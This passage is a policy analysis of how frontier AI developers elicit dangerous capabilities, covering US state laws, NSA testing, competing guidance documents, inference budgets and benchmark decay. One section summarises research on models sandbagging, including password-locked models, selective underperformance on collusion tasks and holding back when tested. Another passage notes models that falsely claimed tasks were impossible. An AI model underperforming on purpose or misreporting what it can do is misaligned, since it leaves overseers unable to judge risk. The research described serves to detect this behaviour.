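California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

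The Act does not define any of these terms or name a document that qualifies. NIST's drafts are not yet finished guidance, let alone national standards. The Frontier Model Forum perhaps has the best claim to speak for an industry consensus, but it presents its report as a description of current methods. A developer could probably satisfy the clause by explaining that it had considered all these documents and adopted only part of one.

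SB 53 has more effect when a developer makes a specific promise, because a developer must comply with its own framework and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company writes that it will follow METR's rules for sorting failures and then leaves every refusal in the final score, it may have broken California law, even though no official ever approved those rules. A company that promises only "robust elicitation" takes much less legal risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. A company can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

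New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause, because legislators revised it to follow California's law closely. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may eventually clarify what it expects of developers, but the clause itself leaves them with the same choice of documents.

Neither state makes any of the published guidance a minimum standard. Their clauses mostly require developers to describe their practices and then follow them, whereas a British regulator would want to know whether the testing was good enough.

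### Classified tests in the United States

The federal government has taken a different approach to the most capable hacking models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it.

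Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release.

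The agencies consult NIST's director on the design of the scheme, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA director consults about whether a model has reached the threshold. The public guidance and the classified tests could therefore develop separately.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same NSA director sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' money, and many of their staff already do classified work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

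The objection is especially strong for elicitation. If the NSA's testers used a poor scaffold, the model might score below the threshold and avoid the designation. Outsiders would not see the failed attempts, so they could not point out that a better scaffold was available.

Still, a regulator can set and apply a standard without causing this problem. HSE does both, but it consults on its standards and publishes them, and a company can challenge its view in court. The NSA does both in secret, which makes mistakes much harder to find.

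Outsiders have learned very little about the criteria. Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, sued for records of the government's framework for reviewing models and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that officials blacked out nearly everything of substance. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, argued that secret criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

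### Can unpublished criteria be good practice?

The NSA's process cannot serve as good practice for the industry because developers cannot follow criteria they have never seen, and HSE requires that good practice can be clearly specified. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers where appropriate, but a developer that learns only its own result still does not know how to test its next model.

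There are good reasons to keep some of it secret, though. A published hacking test could end up in a model's training data, and a detailed account of what the government fears might help an attacker. British nuclear security has a similar problem. The government classifies its assumptions about what attackers could do, but nuclear operators need them to plan their defences, so it shares them with security-cleared people at those companies.

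An AI regulator could do the same with its most sensitive material. It could publish the rules on inference budgets, tools and the treatment of refusals, while keeping the test tasks secret. Cleared staff at the developers could see the unpublished material, and an independent assessor could check the regulator's own elicitation. This would be workable for a handful of large companies but harder on a new developer without cleared staff, and the public would have to take some of the results on trust.

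Congress could also make government testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The programme's tests would have to match or exceed the techniques people are likely to use to get around a model's safeguards, a requirement similar to the EU's rule about matching misuse actors. Developers that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

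### How a document could gain authority

An Approved Code of Practice would give elicitation guidance the most force in Britain, provided elicitation fell under a health and safety duty. If Parliament created a separate duty for AI developers, it would also have to decide whether a code under that duty should have the same effect in court. Either way, the legal duty has to come first, and improving the guidance cannot substitute for it.

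In the EU, the strongest route to official authority is a harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A developer that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the duties it covers, which is more than the Code offers. These standards can take a long time to write. The European bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for standards on the AI Act's high-risk systems, and elicitation methods change faster than most of what those standards cover.

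An international standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) would have wider reach. HSE already lists ISO standards among its possible sources of good practice, and under the EU Code, developers may be able to rely on international standards for the matters they cover. Such a standard is voluntary until a law, regulator or contract requires it, but a regulator could adopt it more easily than a text by one American non-profit.

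Work has begun that could bring parts of NIST's elicitation advice into an international standard. A report published by NIST includes testing and evaluation methods among the areas where AI standards are urgently needed. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists a task group on a "zero draft" for AI testing and evaluation. NIST uses zero drafts as early texts that a standards body can take up and develop.

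Britain has used a similar method for AI security. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was voluntary, but the government intended it from the start as the basis for a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a specification based on it within months. The government could try the same with the AI Security Institute's protocol, after rewriting it for developers and adding the details missing from the public version.

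A regulator's endorsement would be quicker than any of these. Once a relevant duty existed, the regulator could recognise an existing document, or only the parts that were ready. For example, it might accept the International Network's rules on held-out sets and record-keeping straight away and leave the size of the safety margin for later. It would need to specify which version it accepted and for which models, since a general endorsement of "METR's guidance" would leave its scope unclear.

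The EU could do something similar without changing its Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a model for the preparatory work. It compares the Code's requirements on who inside a company is responsible for risk with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns those requirements into priorities and a detailed checklist. A similar report on Appendix 3.2 could identify which published methods count as state of the art, and how much testing a developer must do to match the attackers in its threat model.

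## Do the documents and the developers' own practice agree?

A document passes the consensus test if developers, independent testers and public bodies agree on its methods and main settings, and if developers follow them. The published documents mostly agree on how to run an elicitation experiment, but they differ on how much elicitation is enough, and some do not address it. Developers may follow the advice more closely than their reports show, but the reports seldom include enough detail to tell.

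### Comparing the documents

| | METR | AI Security Institute | Frontier Model Forum | International Network | NIST's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | What the model could do after plausible further work | The upper limit of its abilities | What relevant attackers could realistically get from it | A level suited to the purpose of the test | The best performance testers can get, for misuse risks |
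| Data separation | Development set and held-out set | Keep final test items out of tuning | Check that test questions did not leak into training | Three separate sets | Prevent cheating, such as finding answers online |
| Refusals | Fix them or count them as successes | Fix egregious failures | Test a low-refusal model | Document them and consider a rerun | Covered by the general advice to maximise performance |
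| Fine-tuning | At least a basic amount | Not among the techniques in the public post | Sometimes, in the dangerous subject | Concentrates on prompts and settings | One of several ways to improve performance |
| Inference budget | At least twice the cost of human labour | No figure | No figure | No figure, but balance cost against precision | No figure, but control costs |
| Safety margin | Yes, size not given | No method given | Buffer, expiry date or both, size not given | Outside its scope | Optional, size not given |
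| Reporting | Explain every failed held-out run and sign two declarations | Common format, including negative results | Explain thresholds and possible weaknesses | Record every setting tried and keep full logs | Report uncertainty and avoid broad claims |
| When to stop | After fixing easy failures and addressing the main remaining ones | After exhausting useful prompting techniques | When effort matches realistic attackers | When the result suits the purpose | No fixed point, but allow for attackers who could do more |

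Agreement is strongest on investigating low scores. METR sorts failures by how easily they could be fixed, and the Frontier Model Forum does much the same. The AI Security Institute tells its researchers to look for egregious failures, the International Network tells evaluators to read transcripts, and NIST's benchmark draft has a section on debugging. A developer that published a low score from a single run without investigating it would be ignoring the guidance of all five.

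However, the bodies did not reach these views independently. The Frontier Model Forum lists METR's guidelines and NIST's AI 800-1 among its sources, and the International Network built on NIST's benchmark draft and the AI Security Institute's protocol. HSE would probably still accept the agreement, because it wants informed people to agree and doesn't require them to have worked separately. But the shared sources make the agreement weaker evidence that the methods are right. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses, and a bad guess could have spread from one document to the next.

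The main disagreement is about what testers are trying to find out. The AI Security Institute wants to know the most a model can do, while the International Network says elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities". Both positions make sense. A government worried about biological weapons needs to know what a model could do after a month of expert prompting, but a bank choosing a customer-service model has little reason to care. However, a developer allowed to choose its own purpose can choose a less demanding one and stop testing early.

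The differences over refusals and fine-tuning come partly from who does the testing. A developer can make a low-refusal version of its own model, but the outside evaluators for whom the International Network writes usually depend on the developer to provide one. The Network concedes that these evaluators have no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and advises them to look for refusals in the logs. METR counts a refusal as a success, which requires no special access, but none of the other bodies has adopted this method.

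METR and the Network also differ over the held-out set. METR lets testers repair easily fixed failures on that set, whereas the Network tells evaluators not to look at its items during tuning. A team could satisfy both by finishing its tuning, recording the score, then making the repairs METR allows and recording a second score. If a developer reported only one score, readers would not know which rule it had followed.

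### When can testers stop?

Suppose a team has worked on a model for two weeks. The team has fixed every refusal and software bug and dealt with the five biggest causes of failure on its development set. New kinds of failure keep appearing, and each new prompt still raises the score by about a point.

An inspector who knew all five documents could not say whether the team's two weeks of tuning was enough. Under METR's guidelines, the team may stop tuning and run the held-out set. Under the Forum's approach, it may stop if it is worried about amateur attackers, but probably not if it is worried about a well-funded group. The AI Security Institute's researchers would keep tuning, because there are still helpful prompts to try. The International Network would have the team decide based on the purpose of the test. Under AI 800-1, the team could stop if it accounted for attackers who would continue.

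METR comes closest to a usable answer. In its example protocol, METR says the basic question is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the held-out tasks. If a developer's own team can't get much more out of the model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and that general progress with AI agents may later make the same improvement easy.

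METR also wanted a small team to be able to complete the whole evaluation, including elicitation and running the tasks, in around a month on a budget of a few million dollars. Its answers to common questions give a tighter figure of under $2 million. METR reasoned that a month seems a reasonable time to delay a release or a larger training run. At $2 million each, ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and a much higher bill might become a significant expense for the smallest of the leading developers.

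METR based its figures on what developers could bear. It had no measurement of how much testing it takes to find a dangerous ability, and nobody else seems to have one. A British regulator could not adopt this reasoning unchanged, because HSE ignores a company's finances. The regulator might still reach a similar figure by weighing the cost of testing against the risk.

METR recommends an inference budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. If a task takes a skilled worker eight hours at $100 an hour, the model should get at least $1,600 of computation. Testers may spend less on a hard task that the model is obviously unlikely to complete.

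METR admits that a model that can do dangerous work at 20 times the human cost could still be worrying. It settled on a factor of two partly because the agents of the time made poor use of much larger budgets. That reason has probably weakened. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on agents' computation changes the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

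The right budget also depends on how often the model must succeed. METR's tasks are mostly routine jobs that a model would have to do reliably, one after another, to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeds at each job only 10% of the time will almost never complete a long chain. But somebody trying to make a weapon may need only one success, and a model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. For tasks where one success is enough, METR guesses that testers should allow about ten times the budget and let the model decide how to divide it between attempts.

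The Frontier Model Forum instead matches testing effort to what attackers would realistically achieve "given their resources and available alternatives". An attacker who could get the same help from a textbook or a rival's model has little reason to spend six months on this one, so the developer need not test for that much effort. This is reasonable for a single model, but if every developer pointed to its competitors' models as the easier alternative, each could justify light testing, and nobody would find out what any of the models could do.

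The International Network leaves open whether cheaper tests count as good practice, and it also explicitly leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. It was writing for outside evaluators, who often have small budgets. But a wealthy developer could cite the same uncertainty to defend a cheap test, and nothing in the document would contradict that defense.

| Source | Figure or rule | What it covers |
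|---|---|---|
| METR | Around a month and a few million dollars, or under $2 million in its answers to common questions | The whole evaluation |
| METR | Computation worth at least twice the human labour | Each task |
| METR | Repeat all the tasks until the 95% confidence interval is below the threshold, or treat the model as above it | The final score |
| METR | All easily fixed failures, plus all other major types or the top five causes | Tuning on the development set |
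| Frontier Model Forum | Days | Comparing a model with an earlier one |
| Frontier Model Forum | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if results raise concerns | Bottleneck assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days | Most risks and testing methods |
| International Network | No minimum, and no settled view on cheaper tests | Automated tests |
| AI Security Institute | No figure in the public post | Elicitation experiments |

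The EU's 20 business days are about four weeks, close to METR's month and roughly double the Forum's couple of weeks. The Forum counts from the day testers receive the model, while the EU figure includes time to design the tests. Even so, a developer could finish a bottleneck assessment within the Forum's usual range and fall well short of the EU figure.

Time is also a crude measure of effort. Ten engineers with a large computing budget can do more in a week than two can in a month, and a team can spend 20 days waiting for access. METR's rule about causes of failure is better in this respect, because it refers to what the testers did. No other body has adopted it as a condition for stopping.

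The documents only partly pass the consensus test set out earlier. The bodies broadly agree on methods but not on the number of attempts, the amount of computation or the stopping point. Those choices can determine whether a model appears dangerous.

### What developers report

Companies usually publish their test results in a model report, also called a system card, when they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what these reports should say about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and leading AI companies. Three of the criteria concern elicitation:

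- The report should name the exact version of the model that the company tested.
- It should state which safeguards were active, and any changes the testers made to allow for them.
- It should describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail.

STREAM measures how well a company explains its testing, not how well it tested, so a developer could score well by perfectly describing a weak test. Developers can also keep dangerous details private without losing marks if an independent body, such as the AI Security Institute, has seen them and the report includes a statement from that body.

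Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because the companies were already among the most open about such tests. Two of them usually graded each test separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also sent each company's safety team the grades for its report and considered any objections before finishing.

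None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation for any test, included an example question, or said exactly what evidence would prove the company's conclusions wrong. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met by any report.

| Report | Best result on any one test (criteria at least partly met) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
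| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

How well a single document meets the criteria can vary from test to test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to every test.

One of the examples shows why missing detail matters. OpenAI tested o3 on virology troubleshooting questions that each had one correct choice, and it scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

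A developer using the Forum's first kind of assessment, which compares a new model with an older one, could have concluded from the 59% scores that nothing had changed. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice. But Reed and colleagues point out that the easier version may have reached its limit, and the report did not warn readers of this. OpenAI did explain clearly how it had altered the test on laboratory protocols.

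In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared the model with earlier Gemini models but left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of that test. Still, a regulator told that the model was about as good as an expert would probably decide differently from one told that it was better than the last model.

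These findings are weak evidence that developers under-elicit, because a company may have spent weeks on scaffolds and fine-tuning and described that work in one vague sentence. The reports are also old for this field. OpenAI published the o3 report six days before the Forum issued its account of industry practice, and all three reports came out before the AI Security Institute's protocol and the International Network's guidance. Only METR's guidelines and AI 800-1 were available to all three companies. The comparison therefore can't show whether developers follow the newer documents or how much the companies disclose at the end of 2026.

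OpenAI's later account of its low scores on ARC-AGI-3 includes before-and-after results, which shows that a developer can report elicitation in detail when it wants to. The same information about a biology test would meet many of STREAM's criteria for reporting elicitation, though the developer might have to give some of it to a regulator privately.

### The argument over under-elicitation

McCaslin et al. cite earlier critics, including Adler and Bowen et al., who complained that readers often can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the testers elicited it badly. Bowen et al. also objected to companies reporting results only for models with their safeguards on, because these models can look much safer than they do once someone bypasses the safeguards.

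METR argued in 2024 that a developer that wants a low score usually doesn't need to cheat or even to see the test questions in advance. Developers train most models to be helpful assistants, so the models start out badly prepared for long independent tasks and will do poorly unless somebody elicits them well. A developer that tests carelessly and one that tests dishonestly can therefore get the same result, and an inspector would struggle to tell them apart from the score alone.

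The industry's best answer to the charge of under-elicitation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which lists low-refusal models, extra fine-tuning and close work with post-training teams among its members' "common good practices". If leading developers do these things, the charge is much weaker than their public reports suggest. The Forum also warns that testers can make the opposite mistake and overstate the danger by discounting limitations that attackers are unlikely to overcome.

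That answer would be more convincing if it named specific developers. The Forum describes the field as a whole and says its account does not represent any one company's methods, so an inspector can't use it to establish that a particular developer tested a low-refusal model. Developers can reasonably withhold some details, because full instructions for eliciting dangerous biological information from a model would help the people the tests are supposed to guard against. But that doesn't explain why a report should omit the number of attempts or whether the testers had removed refusals.

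Developers seem to be moving toward agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) refers to an "emerging industry consensus" on the main danger thresholds for hacking ability and on how to test for them. The Forum bases this on discussions among experts at its member firms, so it is useful evidence of what those companies think. It is much weaker evidence of whether independent testers agree, and the consensus test requires both groups to agree.

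### What outsiders think of NIST's draft

When NIST published its benchmark draft, it said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Two of the public comments suggest that outsiders accept the general approach and want NIST to go further.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls the draft's structure well designed. Its primary recommendation is that NIST address reliability throughout the draft rather than as an optional extra. Reliability covers whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe harm when it does. The comment also asks NIST to make repeated runs of each task a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of 14 leading models, the Princeton researchers ran each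 task five times and often got different outcomes from the same agent under identical conditions. They call these findings preliminary.

Elicitation for dangerous abilities has a different aim from reliability testing, because an attacker can discard failed attempts and use the one that succeeds. Both require repeated runs, however. A model that succeeds once in five attempts is unreliable for ordinary work but could still be a serious danger, and a single run would most likely record it as a failure.

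The researchers also support releasing transcripts, which the draft lists as an emerging practice. They want NIST to treat it as necessary for any meaningful assessment of an agent's safety. The Box Commons asked NIST to cover tests used for certification and to acknowledge in the draft that people without technical training will rely on the results. Neither comment came from an AI developer, so they don't show whether the companies would accept stricter rules.

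### Agreement on reading the logs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of agreement across organisations. Its contributors come from the AI Security Institute, NIST's AI centre, METR, RAND, Princeton, Cambridge and the software group Meridian Labs. The paper sets out a common procedure for examining logs, which are the full records of what a model wrote, which tools it used and what happened as a result. The procedure runs from choosing a question to checking that any automated detector works.

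Their main example is an elicitation problem. They gave models 40 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, five times the limit in METR's GPT-4 experiment. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found models declining important steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway.

They first searched the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. They then had another AI model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It chose the same category as a human researcher 99% of the time. While checking its work, they noticed that some models had abandoned the task and claimed it was impossible, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

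A developer that counted only explicit refusals would have recorded those runs as genuine failures. The better method also makes METR's rule on refusals more practical, because testers can find the affected runs without reading every transcript and rerun them. Dubois and colleagues suggest using detectors in this way to trigger further elicitation.

The paper is cautious about its own procedure, acknowledging that a standard approach "is still missing" and that much of what researchers know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. Researchers don't know, for example, how many transcripts a person should check before trusting an automated detector. The listed affiliations include no AI developer, so the paper shows that public bodies and independent testers are working together, but not that the companies agree.

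*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes the failure of log analysis to become standard partly to a lack of good tools. It recommends that developers release the logs of their internal tests by default, with personal details removed and access limited to independent evaluators where necessary. Those evaluators could then check how many attempts a developer allowed, whether refusals had lowered the score, and whether the testers had stopped while easy improvements remained.

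## Do the recommended methods work, and for how long?

Most of the recommended methods bring out abilities that a simpler test would miss, but how well they work depends on the model and the task, and the specific settings go out of date quickly. For example, giving a model a large inference budget is still good advice, but budgets that seemed large in 2024 are now far too small for hacking tests.

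### What a larger budget reveals

AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much AI models' hacking results depend on how much work the models are allowed to do per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, covers models released up to and including November 2025. Each organisation ran some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step by the model and the result it sees. Both used software that condenses the earlier part of a long attempt so the model can keep track of it.

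Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. On AISI's tasks, their success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

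The extra testing was cheap. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 71 tasks with five attempts each, the size of the hacking suite in a later AISI study, would cost about $3,550 per model. A leading developer would struggle to argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate.

The number of tokens needed would climb steeply beyond that point, however. AISI imagines a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If its success rate kept rising by the same amount with each doubling, another 25 percentage points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI also warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

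AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the difference as a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

| | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The most advanced models, from a fitted trend | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

If a developer had promised tighter security for any model that could do a full day of an expert hacker's work, the most advanced models would fall well short of that threshold on the smaller budget but pass it on the larger one. The 14-hour figure is rough, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert only 12 hours.

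AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. For example, The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

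This supports METR's 2024 rule that a model should get computation worth at least twice the human labour, since the budget then grows with the task. The rule has remained useful because it sets no fixed number of tokens. It is also demanding by current standards. If labour costs $100 an hour, a 20-hour task would require at least $4,000 of computation. AISI ran its simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most about $120 at the prices in its March study.

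### Where extra computation does not help

Hacking may be unusually sensitive to the budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach in other subjects, running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting answers in both conditions, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was correct.

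| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tried | Average gain over the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
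| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The usual budgets for the software tests were already large, so the small gains there don't mean that budgets are unimportant. On HealthBench, however, models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times the usual one. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

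These results are a poor guide to whether a larger budget would help on a test of biological weapons knowledge. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam both consist of questions that models answer without tools, but a larger budget helped a great deal on one and hardly at all on the other. A developer would have to try several budgets on its own test to find out.

The gain also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they were not. Somebody breaking into a network can usually tell whether it worked, but a novice following a model's laboratory advice may not find out for weeks. Counting a run as a success if any of its answers is correct is therefore reasonable for hacking but too generous for some other dangers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without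 feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

One recommendation is that testers publish a curve of results at different budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. All ten models that AISI tested on the 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so that budget was too small to show their limits. A flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit, because a poor scaffold or a cap on the number of steps can also stop it improving.

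### Models that hide what they can do

More computation improves a model's performance, but may do nothing if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). This is hard to study because testers don't know how well the model could perform if it weren't sandbagging.

*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) avoids this problem by using models with known hidden abilities. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. They could then try to elicit the ability without the password and compare the result with what the model could do with it. Models made with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material, resisted elicitation better than those made in the standard way.

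On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the actual ability of both kinds of model. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, failed on both. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. There were also signs that combining techniques works better than using one alone, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

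This is a problem for guidance that concentrates on prompting, as the International Network's does. A tester could complete a checklist of prompting methods and still miss an ability that a short round of training would have exposed. Many outside testers could not fine-tune a model because they have no access to the weights. However, the researchers built these models to hide abilities in a particular way, and a model that had learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

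Fine-tuning can fail as well. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, a US organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, gives an example. A developer collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model does badly at one of the test tasks, colluding with another AI system. It may be unable to collude, or it may be sandbagging on that task alone because collusion is especially useful to it. Training on the first five tasks would not have corrected such sandbagging.

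Training a model to imitate people also has limits, because a model's best way of doing a task may differ from a person's. Redwood Research notes that in one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might lose that advantage and look weaker than it is.

Redwood suggests looking for suspicious patterns, such as a model that scores below the trend of earlier models or fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. These patterns may expose a model that sandbags on a few tasks. If it sandbags on many, engineers trying to make it more useful may train the habit out of it by accident. This is reassuring for ordinary skills like programming, but less so for unusual abilities, because nobody knows what score to expect.

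Redwood thought the models of its time could barely manage this kind of deception. Models have become much more capable since, so developers should no longer skip the checks on that assumption. A model that can tell when it is being tested is a particular worry, since it can hold back in the test and perform normally for customers. "The testers looked for sandbagging" is therefore too weak a checklist item. An inspector would want to know whether the testers fine-tuned the model on tasks close to the dangerous ones, and whether their procedure had ever recovered an ability that somebody had deliberately hidden.

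### What happened to the benchmarks named in 2025

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum gave examples of benchmarks that developers commonly used to compare a new model with an old one. They included LAB-Bench and WMDP for biology, SWE-bench for software engineering, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for general knowledge. The Forum said that the choice of benchmarks changes rapidly and that useful ones still distinguish between models. By that standard, at least two of its examples are no longer useful for frontier models.

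*GPQA Diamond*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists the best scores on the most widely used part of GPQA. As of September 2026 the top three were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models. Scores this high have almost no room to rise, so a developer that used GPQA for a relative capability assessment would find that its new model scored about the same as its last one, however much better the new model was. Under the Forum's approach, that could count as evidence of low risk.

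OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped using the standard version of SWE-bench, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining tasks were hard or faulty, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about a sixth of the whole set, had flawed tests that could reject a correct solution. Models had also seen some of the problems and answers in training.

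Flawed tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, so the score is hard to correct. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. A regulator that wrote the old benchmark into a rule in April 2025 would have required a test that its creator rejected ten months later.

Hacking benchmarks have become outdated even faster. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found no public benchmark hard enough to measure the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Researchers produced two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, over the next month or so. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

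### From the first simulated network to the hardest

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers the first two: The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, AISI saw performance rise with the inference budget and found no plateau. No model had yet finished either attack.

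That changed in April, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table continues to December with figures from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

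| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, the industrial system | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
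| December | Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

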